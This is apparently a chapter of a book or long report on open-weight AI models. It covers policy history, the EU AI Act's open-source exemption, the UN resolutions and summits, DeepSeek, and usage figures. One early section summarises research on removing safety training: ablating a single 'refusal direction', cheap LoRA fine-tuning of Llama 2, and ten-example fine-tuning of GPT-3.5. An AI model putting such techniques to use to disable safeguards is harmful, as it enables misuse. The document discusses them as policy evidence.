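The argument that scrutiny brings safety comes from software, where outsiders read the code, find flaws that the developer missed and propose repairs that every user can install. The best-known test of the argument is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free program that protected much of the web's encrypted traffic. The flaw sat in public code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014, so publishing the code had not guaranteed that anyone would look. After the discovery, the maintainers issued a repair that anybody could check.

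Researchers have found comparable uses for published weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern of activity that largely determined whether it refused. They could not have done this to a closed model from outside. Anyone who wants to build stronger safeguards needs to know how weak the present ones are, but the same finding can be used to disable them. When the researchers removed the pattern from the weights, the models answered harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities.

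Scrutiny of open models protects people well against accidental failures, as it does with open-source software. It protects them much less against deliberate misuse, because the attacker would have to install the repair. OpenSSL's users were themselves at risk from Heartbleed, so they had every reason to install the repair. A hospital whose open model gives bad advice about drug doses will likewise want the corrected version. A fraudster who uses an open model to write scam messages has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

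Removing safeguards is also cheap. Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and a short period of further training can undo this. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so with Meta's Llama 2 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). Using one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the largest version's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1 per cent.

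Closed models have had similar weaknesses. In another 2023 experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could screen the examples that customers uploaded, close accounts and correct the model for everybody at once. Meta could do none of this for copies of Llama 2 that people had downloaded, and it would not usually know if somebody had misused them.

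None of these experiments measured how much harm an unguarded model would do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argued for measuring marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, criminals could write fraudulent e-mails before language models existed, and spam filters stop many such e-mails whoever wrote them. The paper found that most earlier studies had not made this comparison. It also found a considerable added risk from open image generators, which people were using to make fake intimate pictures of real people. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used the same approach in a July 2024 report, which found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point and recommended that the government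 keep monitoring them.

Marginal risk is a sensible test for one model, but it can mislead when regulators apply it to a long series. Each new open model may add only a little risk beyond its predecessor, which stays available permanently and becomes part of the baseline. A regulator could therefore approve every release and end up accepting a total increase in risk that it would have rejected as a single step. The test also depends on measuring abilities that change quickly, and by 2026 new measurements of open models' abilities in cyber attacks had reopened the question in Washington.

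Developers may be able to reduce the danger before they publish a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training, far longer than models with ordinary safeguards, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. They could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. The method is also unlikely to work as well for hacking, because attackers need mostly the same knowledge as programmers. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's researchers, had signed Mozilla's statement, whose signers had said that openness would produce this kind of safety research.

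Testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones because an open release cannot be undone. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back. Meta published its policy in February 2025, promising not to release a model it rated as high-risk until it had reduced the danger. Meta would do the rating itself, but the policy included in writing the exception that Zuckerberg had mentioned to Dwarkesh Patel.

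### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. It adopted the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March, and the Chinese one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July. Both are non-binding and cover only civilian AI. The American text had 123 co-sponsors, including China, and the Chinese text had more than 140 sponsors and American support (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*).

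The American and Chinese resolutions share most of their vocabulary but differ in how often they use each term. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears about twenty times in the body of the American resolution (reproduced in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49*, 2024) and four times in the Chinese one. The proportions are roughly reversed for "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries train people and acquire technology.

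| | American-led resolution, March 2024 | Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Testing before deployment, human oversight, privacy, labels on AI-generated content | General requirement that AI be safe and respect human rights; nothing on privacy or labels |
| Help for poorer countries | Funding, technical assistance and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | The same, with training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres |
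| Open-source AI | Research into its benefits and risks | Governments to weigh its benefits and risks when expanding its use |
| Role of the UN | A unique contribution to global consensus | A central, coordinating role in development cooperation |
| New money | None | None |
| Follow-up | UN bodies to assess and improve their work | A report by the secretary-general, within existing resources |

China's own resolution replaced its 2023 request to make AI available to the public on open-source terms with a suggestion that governments consider the benefits and risks. Because every member had to accept the text, it could hardly have been stronger, and it shows what members could agree on in 2024. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" likewise meant that a company or government with valuable technology could refuse to transfer it.

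Both resolutions contain the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American resolution it appears in a paragraph about collaboration with companies and civic groups. China moved it into a paragraph of its own, addressed to the whole international community. On the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American measures did not foster such an environment, and criticised a proposed rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He was trying to trap Washington with its own words, a tactic that had worked on the European Union's members over enlargement. It failed because other governments could remind Washington of the phrase but could not enforce it, and the US Treasury issued its final rule that October. The phrase could equally embarrass Beijing, which kept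 several American AI services out of its own market.

The Chinese resolution gave more attention than the American one to what poorer countries lacked, and less to what safe AI would require. The practical results came from work outside both resolutions. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that China and Zambia now co-chair a group of friends for AI capacity-building, which brings together eighty countries and UN bodies and holds seminars. Basu, a researcher on cyber diplomacy, expects China to use such forums to build support for state control of technology, but finds that developing countries have accepted the training without endorsing Beijing's programme as a whole.

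### Europe puts a definition into law

In the EU, calling a model open source could change a company's legal duties. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, applies extra rules to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

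Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, does not have to draw up technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because releasing weights reveals little about the data or copyright compliance. The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

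Many groups wanted an exemption, for different reasons. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft whose duties for large models also covered open ones. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future then published a joint paper asking lawmakers to make the duties fit open development. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Hugging Face earns money from hosting models, but the other four are non-profits whose volunteers could not have afforded a legal department. Meta was also lobbying for open models at the time. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral had campaigned for something similar, and the French government largely shared its position.

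EU governments approved the final text of the AI Act on 2 February 2024. On 26 February Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had been told that the law threatened Europe's independent, open developer. Mistral's decision was defensible, since it needed income and kept publishing smaller models. In December 2025 it released its flagship, Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence. Its openness has varied with its commercial position, and the Act's open-source exemption rightly depends on each model's licence rather than the company's reputation.

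The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, set out how the Commission would interpret the exemption. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to ask permission. The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for instance by offering it only on a website with advertisements, although it may sell optional support (European Commission, 2025). A licence may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, which the Open Source Initiative's definition would not allow. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

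Three models show that the licence and the amount of training are separate tests. A common way to estimate the operations used in training is to multiply the model's parameters by the tokens in its training data and then by six, because each token takes roughly six operations per parameter.

| Model | Parameters × training tokens × 6 | Share of the 10^25 limit | Licence | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
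| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion × 6 trillion × 6 = 1.2 × 10^24 | 12 per cent | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion × 15.6 trillion × 6 = 7.5 × 10^23 | 7 per cent | Llama licence | No, because of the licence |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion × 6 = 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 per cent | Llama licence | No, on either test |

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes OLMo 2's training data and code as well as its weights. Without the exemption, the institute would have to appoint a representative in Europe to give the model away there. The small Llama model took less training but does not qualify for the exemption because of the 700-million-user clause in its licence. The largest Llama would still have faced the full set of duties if Meta had released it under the Apache licence. All three models came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027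 to comply.

The limit measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's ability. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the same method puts its training at about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. V3 nevertheless competed with far more expensive models. The Commission's power to designate models is meant for such cases.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, requires security only until a developer publishes the weights, since protecting them against theft makes little sense after that. It also excuses a developer from securing a model that is weaker than one already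 available for download, so a strong open release can reduce the security duties of closed competitors.

The open-source exemption gives developers less relief than the campaign over it might suggest, because a developer that publishes weights and usable instructions has already done part of the required documentation, and the models that most worry safety researchers do not qualify. Its larger effect has been to give "open source" a legal meaning that Meta and others cannot change through advertising.

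The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in Europe, wrote that the office had been very cooperative until then.

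### Paris, February 2025

France had supported open models at Bletchley, and it named its own summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Anne Bouverot, whom President Emmanuel Macron chose to organise it, had signed Mozilla's statement. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting on openness and safety in San Francisco as an official event leading up to the Paris summit (Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024)).

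In Paris, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, discussed open models with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety. Fu acknowledged that open source carried risks but thought it helped people find and fix weaknesses in time, and she was more concerned by the complete secrecy of some large companies' models. Bengio accepted that open designs made problems easier to find but warned that bad actors could misuse open models (Fu, in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit*). Fu's concern about secrecy applied to American companies, which at the time sold most of the leading closed models.

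About sixty countries, including China, India and most of the EU, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement did not define "open" or require signatories to publish anything.

The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and that governments should be suspicious when large established companies ask for safety regulation. The British government thought the statement too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Vance also warned countries against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian governments, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Since 2020 American diplomats had moved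 from asking for trustworthy suppliers of base stations to asking for trustworthy suppliers of AI, in both cases with China in mind.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and made access its main theme. The delegates produced a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which encouraged countries to share basic resources such as models, data and computing power. About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, and this time the United States, Britain and China were all among them.

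American officials still opposed global governance of AI, which Michael Kratsios, the head of their delegation, rejected outright in New Delhi. They could accept the declaration because it required nothing of them that they did not already want to do. To them, wide access meant other countries buying American products. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, whom Basu quotes, and that stack began with American chips. A country could gain a great deal from buying those chips, but it would depend on Washington for permission to buy more.

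| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | Money for public or development purposes | Investment announced by companies and funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; the US, Britain and China included | £80 million for AI in Africa | Not a purpose of the summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries; China and India included, the US and Britain not | $400 million for Current AI, a new foundation | €109 billion, in France |
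| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations; the US, Britain and China included | A voluntary charter with no budget | More than $250 billion for infrastructure, mostly in India |

The number of signatories grew partly because Britain had invited only a small group and partly because the texts became easier to sign. Bletchley's participants at least named a danger and arranged to study it, whereas a government could endorse the New Delhi declaration without changing any policy.

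Funding for inclusion was small compared with investment in the host country. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others promised £80 million for work with African innovators and institutions. The $400 million for Current AI, which was to fund open data, tools and models in the public interest, was less than half of one per cent of the investment Macron announced for data centres and other AI projects in France. Current AI's founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

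The more modest promises have been kept best. The scientific report that countries commissioned at Bletchley, led by Bengio, was published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. British and American government testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. Current AI, which came out of the Paris summit, hired staff and a chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who had also signed Mozilla's statement. Companies and foundations at the same summit put $27 million into ROOST, which builds free online-safety tools. ROOST worked with OpenAI on a safety-classification model, which OpenAI published with open weights in October 2025. The investors behind the largest French project chose a site at Fouju, outside Paris, and planned to open their first data centre there in 2028.

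The Indian start-up Sarvam presented two language models at the summit, trained with government-subsidised computing power, and published their weights in March 2026. It will take years to check whether companies keep their larger investment pledges. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, promised about $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035 respectively. Microsoft told delegates that it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030, a phrase that covers spending it had already planned. Its planned data centre in Kenya fell through in 2026.

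## DeepSeek, Washington's turn to open models, and who uses them, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 Beijing called on countries to share AI on open-source terms. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, a Hangzhou offshoot of a hedge fund, did so by publishing the weights of its R1 model. R1 was the open model most people were talking about when Fu Ying defended open-source AI in Paris three weeks later.

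### What R1 changed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tried each problem many times, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, a few months before. On a hard American school mathematics contest, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems and o1 79.2 per cent.

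OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Companies could also run R1 themselves without paying DeepSeek, which released it under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Llama's licence, it has no limit on the number of users, no naming rule and no exclusion of Europeans. DeepSeek also expressly allowed distillation, but it did not release the training data or most of the training code.

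Many newspapers reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million. That figure was the price of renting chips for the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek noted in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

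Chinese leaders quickly embraced the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, on the day of R1's release and another with Xi four weeks later. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In Washington, some thought R1 proved that controls on chips had failed. Others wanted tighter controls, and they could cite Liang, who had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that a shortage of advanced chips held DeepSeek back more than a lack of money did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that changing this was not its highest priority.

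Elsewhere, people mostly tried DeepSeek through its app, which within weeks was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. India had banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020, but ten days after the release its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. India could do this because DeepSeek had published the models' weights.

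### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Before R1, Chinese companies had no common policy on releasing model weights. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would beat open ones, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Jin and colleagues note that two successful start-ups, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also moved from a mixture of open and closed models to a more open approach. Because these companies changed course within months of R1's success, they were probably responding more to the market than to a principle.

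One reason is the shortage of chips. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit for almost three weeks because it did not have enough servers. Customers could still use R1, since Microsoft, Amazon and the large Chinese cloud companies were already running it on their own servers. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less by letting others run its model, and it still gets the reputation for making it.

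A second reason is distrust. Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers but banned its own employees from using DeepSeek, a ban mentioned in ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft could do both because the weights run on its own computers, while the DeepSeek app sends what people type to China. Publishing the weights lets a Chinese company that wants foreign business customers avoid this concern about data, which no privacy policy could resolve.

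Start-ups also need developers and investors to notice them. Moonshot had a popular Chinese chatbot but was little known abroad until it opened its Kimi models, and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba has a more familiar motive, which is to sell computing power. Developers who build on its free Qwen models may rent that power from Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI equipment over three years. It did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model of its 2025 generation, and sold access to it instead.

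Jin and colleagues add a political explanation, arguing that American export controls made open models more valuable to China because nobody abroad can cut off a model that runs locally. Chinese plans had encouraged open source for years before the controls, so the researchers looked for a change in behaviour. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them, before and after major American policy announcements. Copies of China-linked projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, and copies of American ones by 0.012. The Chinese increase is much larger in proportion, but it amounts to only about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. Chinese models were also improving quickly over the same years for other reasons. The result is compatible with the researchers' explanation but is weak evidence for it.

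Liang has answered the commercial objection that giving away a model hands it to competitors. His argument, as Alex He (2026) reports in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, is that running a leading model well is difficult even with the weights, and running it very cheaply is harder still, so a company that is good at both can publish its model and still win customers. A chip earns the most when it works on many requests at once, so a host with many steady customers can keep its chips full, while one with few customers pays for idle time.

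Suppose a free model's developer and a newcomer both host the model on identical servers that cost $16 an hour each. The developer's server produces 40 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 40 cents a million. The newcomer's produces only 16 million, at a cost of $1 a million. If the developer charges 70 cents a million, it earns 30 cents on each million, and the newcomer loses 30 cents by matching the price.

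In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of running its models. It had used an average of 227 servers with eight chips each, which would have cost $87,072 to rent at $2 per chip per hour. At R1's list prices, the traffic would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek acknowledged that its actual income was much lower, because the app was free and V3 was cheaper than R1.

Liang's argument is most convincing when applied to small rivals. Amazon and Alibaba have more chips and customers than DeepSeek, so they should be able to reach similar costs, and DeepSeek published code for several of its efficiency techniques in February 2025. The shortage of chips also weakens the argument, since a company cannot use its low costs to take the whole market without enough machines to serve it. Many companies now compete to host open models. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers'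 requests on to the models they choose. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 hosting companies, up from 78 a year earlier.

Alex He doubts that Chinese openness will last if Chinese companies catch up with American ones, because they would then have more to protect. Beijing has since drafted export controls of its own.

### The American plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended encouraging open weights. The Biden administration had treated them mainly as a risk to monitor. The recommendation rested partly on practical reasons that Zuckerberg had given a year earlier, such as independence from a single supplier, and partly on academics' need for access to the weights for research. The plan also said that open models had "geostrategic value", because they could become the global standard in some areas of business and research, and that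 America needed leading ones "founded on American values".

Zuckerberg had made the same case to investors for an American standard that January. A separate dispute arose over how Washington should treat popular Chinese models, with some proposing to restrict them.

The plan let companies decide whether to publish their models and had no budget. It asked agencies to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to encourage small businesses to use open models. Three weeks later the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, announced $75 million for open models at the Allen Institute for AI, and Nvidia added $77 million. The combined $152 million, spread over five years, was a lot for the institute but less than Meta was spending on AI equipment in a day. The Department of Energy later began a Genesis Open Models Initiative to provide open models for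 science.

OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, thirteen days after the plan. The plan is very unlikely to have caused the release, because Altman had announced an open model in March. Nvidia expanded Nemotron, its own family of open models. Its motive is obvious, since nearly everyone who runs a free model needs chips.

Executive Order 14320, issued the same day, had the more familiar aim of exporting American products. It told the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. The department requested comments in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and companies could apply from April to the end of June 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a package has five layers: data centres and chips, data systems, models, security, and applications. The models need not be open. The program excludes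 Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

In a press release from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said he hoped the world's next AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". The programme offers help from American diplomats, faster decisions on export licences and priority access to federal loans. It has no dedicated fund comparable to the one Eximbank used for Uganda's fibre. Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In September the Commerce Department's website still named no winner, and it listed a second route, for companies bidding on a particular foreign contract, as "coming soon".

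Under this policy, a foreign ministry can keep its copy of gpt-oss, but it depends on American chips, licences and cloud companies for as long as it uses a package. The Carnegie Endowment, which had urged Washington to promote AI exports, counted that dependence as an advantage because cloud access could be restricted as needed and supplying the world's AI infrastructure would give Washington a way to deny adversaries access. A government worried about digital sovereignty could see the same argument as a reason to download the model and buy hardware from several countries.

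### Counting the users

Americans and Chinese both say that openness wins users, and several sets of figures seem to support them. Nathan Lambert, who had told Fortune that Llama 2 was not fully open source, now campaigns for better American open models through the ATOM Project. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

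Chinese models were also the basis for about 70 per cent of the new adapted models uploaded in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. An adapted model is a better sign of real work than a download, since somebody has to train and upload it. But spam still distorted at least one month of the data, even though Lambert and Brand excluded adapted models with five or fewer downloads.

The download totals have the same weakness as Meta's. Automated systems can fetch the same files many times, which inflates the figures for small models most. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total. Six small Qwen models had as many downloads in February 2026 as everything that OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu had published. The count also omits ModelScope, a Chinese site, and cannot include closed models. It therefore shows who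 leads among open models, but it doesn't show whether people prefer open models to closed ones.

OpenRouter's data do include both kinds. Open-weight models handled 31 per cent of the tokens on the service in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of these tokens now come from agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and resend their earlier work to the model at each step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a person's, and 99 per cent of the agents' tokens were text sent to the model rather than written by it. Customers use mostly cheap models for this work. They still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, paying roughly ten times as much per token as for open-weight ones.

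Chinese media report OpenRouter's weekly rankings with enthusiasm. Between 16 and 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens against 19 trillion for the three American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion. Models below ninth place processed the other 38 per cent of the week's 210 trillion tokens. Yicai also warned that the rankings exclude sales through developers' own services, cloud companies and consumer apps. Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, was less careful and described a week's traffic on OpenRouter as what "AI models worldwide processed". Google alone had reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, or about 300 trillion a week, which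 is more than OpenRouter handled in any week of 2026 up to late November.

The split between traffic and spending also appears within single tasks. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed American model, took 22 per cent of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model, came second with 10.1 per cent, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, on a Chinese state website.

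Scientists leave a more detailed record, because they have to describe their methods. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software trained on labelled passages, which was right about 89 per cent of the time, then separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, leaving 157,446 papers. About 40 per cent of these used only one family of models. They are the most informative, since researchers who compare many models will include the well-known open ones anyway.

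In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of the single-family papers used open weights, and about three in five of those used Chinese models. American models, open and closed, still accounted for roughly 65 per cent of all single-family papers. Publication takes months, so the figures reflect researchers' earlier choices.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 (open models only) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
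| Tokens on OpenRouter, 16 to 22 November 2026 (nine most used models) | 111 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Spending on software tasks on OpenRouter, leading model from each country | 10.1 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Scientific papers using one family of models, January to June 2026 | About 27 per cent | About 65 per cent |

The Chinese lead is largest where people pay little or nothing.

### Poorer countries

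The best country-level figures come from Microsoft, which estimates AI use from anonymous data that its software collects, adjusted for the types of device people own, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89 per cent in China, 56 in Belarus, 49 in Cuba and 43 in Russia. It estimates that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. However, the published map shows African countries only in broad bands, and Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers, so they need large adjustments for Africa, where most people go online by phone. Microsoft also sells services that compete with DeepSeek's, so it has some interest in making the Chinese challenge look serious.

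These figures are for the free chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's machines. Most users had no contact with the open weights. They needed no credit card, and in many places DeepSeek was the default assistant on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, as ClickOrlando reported. Microsoft also mentions promotion by Huawei and links with telephone companies. Many of those companies already did business with Huawei through the Digital Silk Road.

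Free models have not closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The difference had grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in under a year. Only about two-thirds of people in the South are online, compared with nine in ten in the North. Dividing use by internet access gives very roughly 23 per cent of people online in the South and 31 per cent in the North, so lack of internet access explains perhaps two-fifths of the gap. Microsoft lists electricity and digital skills among the other causes, and free models provide neither these nor internet access.

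### Language, price and quality

Meta's experience is the closest thing to a test of whether calling a product open is enough to win users. No company had praised open AI more loudly. Lambert and Brand, who counted only the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, found that Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of that traffic in January 2025 and none by August, four months after the disappointing Llama 4. In Dunivin's single-family papers, Llama fell from 12 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026, while Qwen rose to 22 per cent and Europe's Mistral remained below 1 per cent. All three offered open weights, but Qwen offered better models in more sizes.

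Good American open models were widely downloaded. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, the larger gpt-oss model had about twenty times as many downloads as that benchmark. DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below the benchmark for its size.

Lack of alternatives explains much of the rest. DeepSeek's largest shares abroad were in countries where American companies restrict their services. Hardly anyone used it in countries such as Israel and South Korea, where people already had assistants that suited them. Price matters more in developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Alibaba advertised 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta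 advertised twelve for Llama 4. The Carnegie analysts could not tell whether Qwen was much better in those languages or Alibaba made bolder claims.

Open weights have an effect of their own, but much of it works through price. Anyone may host DeepSeek's models, so hosts have to compete on price, while a closed model is sold only by its developer and the partners it chooses. Open weights also matter to people who can't send their data elsewhere.

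In Dunivin's model, which adjusts for date and field, Chinese open models were chosen in 37.1 per cent of papers that used a single model family and had a Chinese institution among their lead authors' affiliations. In such papers with no visible link to China, Chinese open models were chosen in 9.2 per cent and other open models in 18.5 per cent. Jin and colleagues, however, found that Chinese and American researchers engaged with Chinese models at similar rates. Both findings can be right if researchers everywhere test Chinese models but mainly those in China rely on one alone. Jin and colleagues also found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in American patents, though engineers at American companies wrote about them in research papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers prefer not to name a Chinese model. If so, even a permissive licence does not make a product politically neutral.

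### Does the message persuade anyone?

Very few researchers have directly tested whether describing an AI service as an open public good makes people more likely to choose it. A proper test would describe the same service to some people that way and to others by its price and abilities, then compare how many in each group chose it. The published surveys and experiments cover broader questions. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI well. The median was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. China was the least trusted of the three even though DeepSeek's open release had been famous for months, but there is no way to know what China's figure would have been without it.

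*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior*, by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people in 19 countries watched real Chinese and American government messages. The Chinese messages made viewers more favourable to China's political and economic system. But the messages were about growth and competent government rather than AI, and the experiment measured opinions soon after viewing. People can also ignore such videos outside an experiment.

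Officials are even harder to study, because they rarely explain purchases in public or take part in experiments. Chinese state media do address them. Lim and Wen (2026) reported in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, for Singapore's Straits Times, that in July 2026 an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV proposed "another order" built on an open-source AI ecosystem, while other outlets accused Washington of erecting an "AI Iron Curtain". But officials' decisions depend on much else. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips. American officials had warned a few days earlier that using those chips anywhere could break American export rules. Within a day the deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, though Malaysians could still download the model.

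## The American dispute over open models, July 2025 to December 2026

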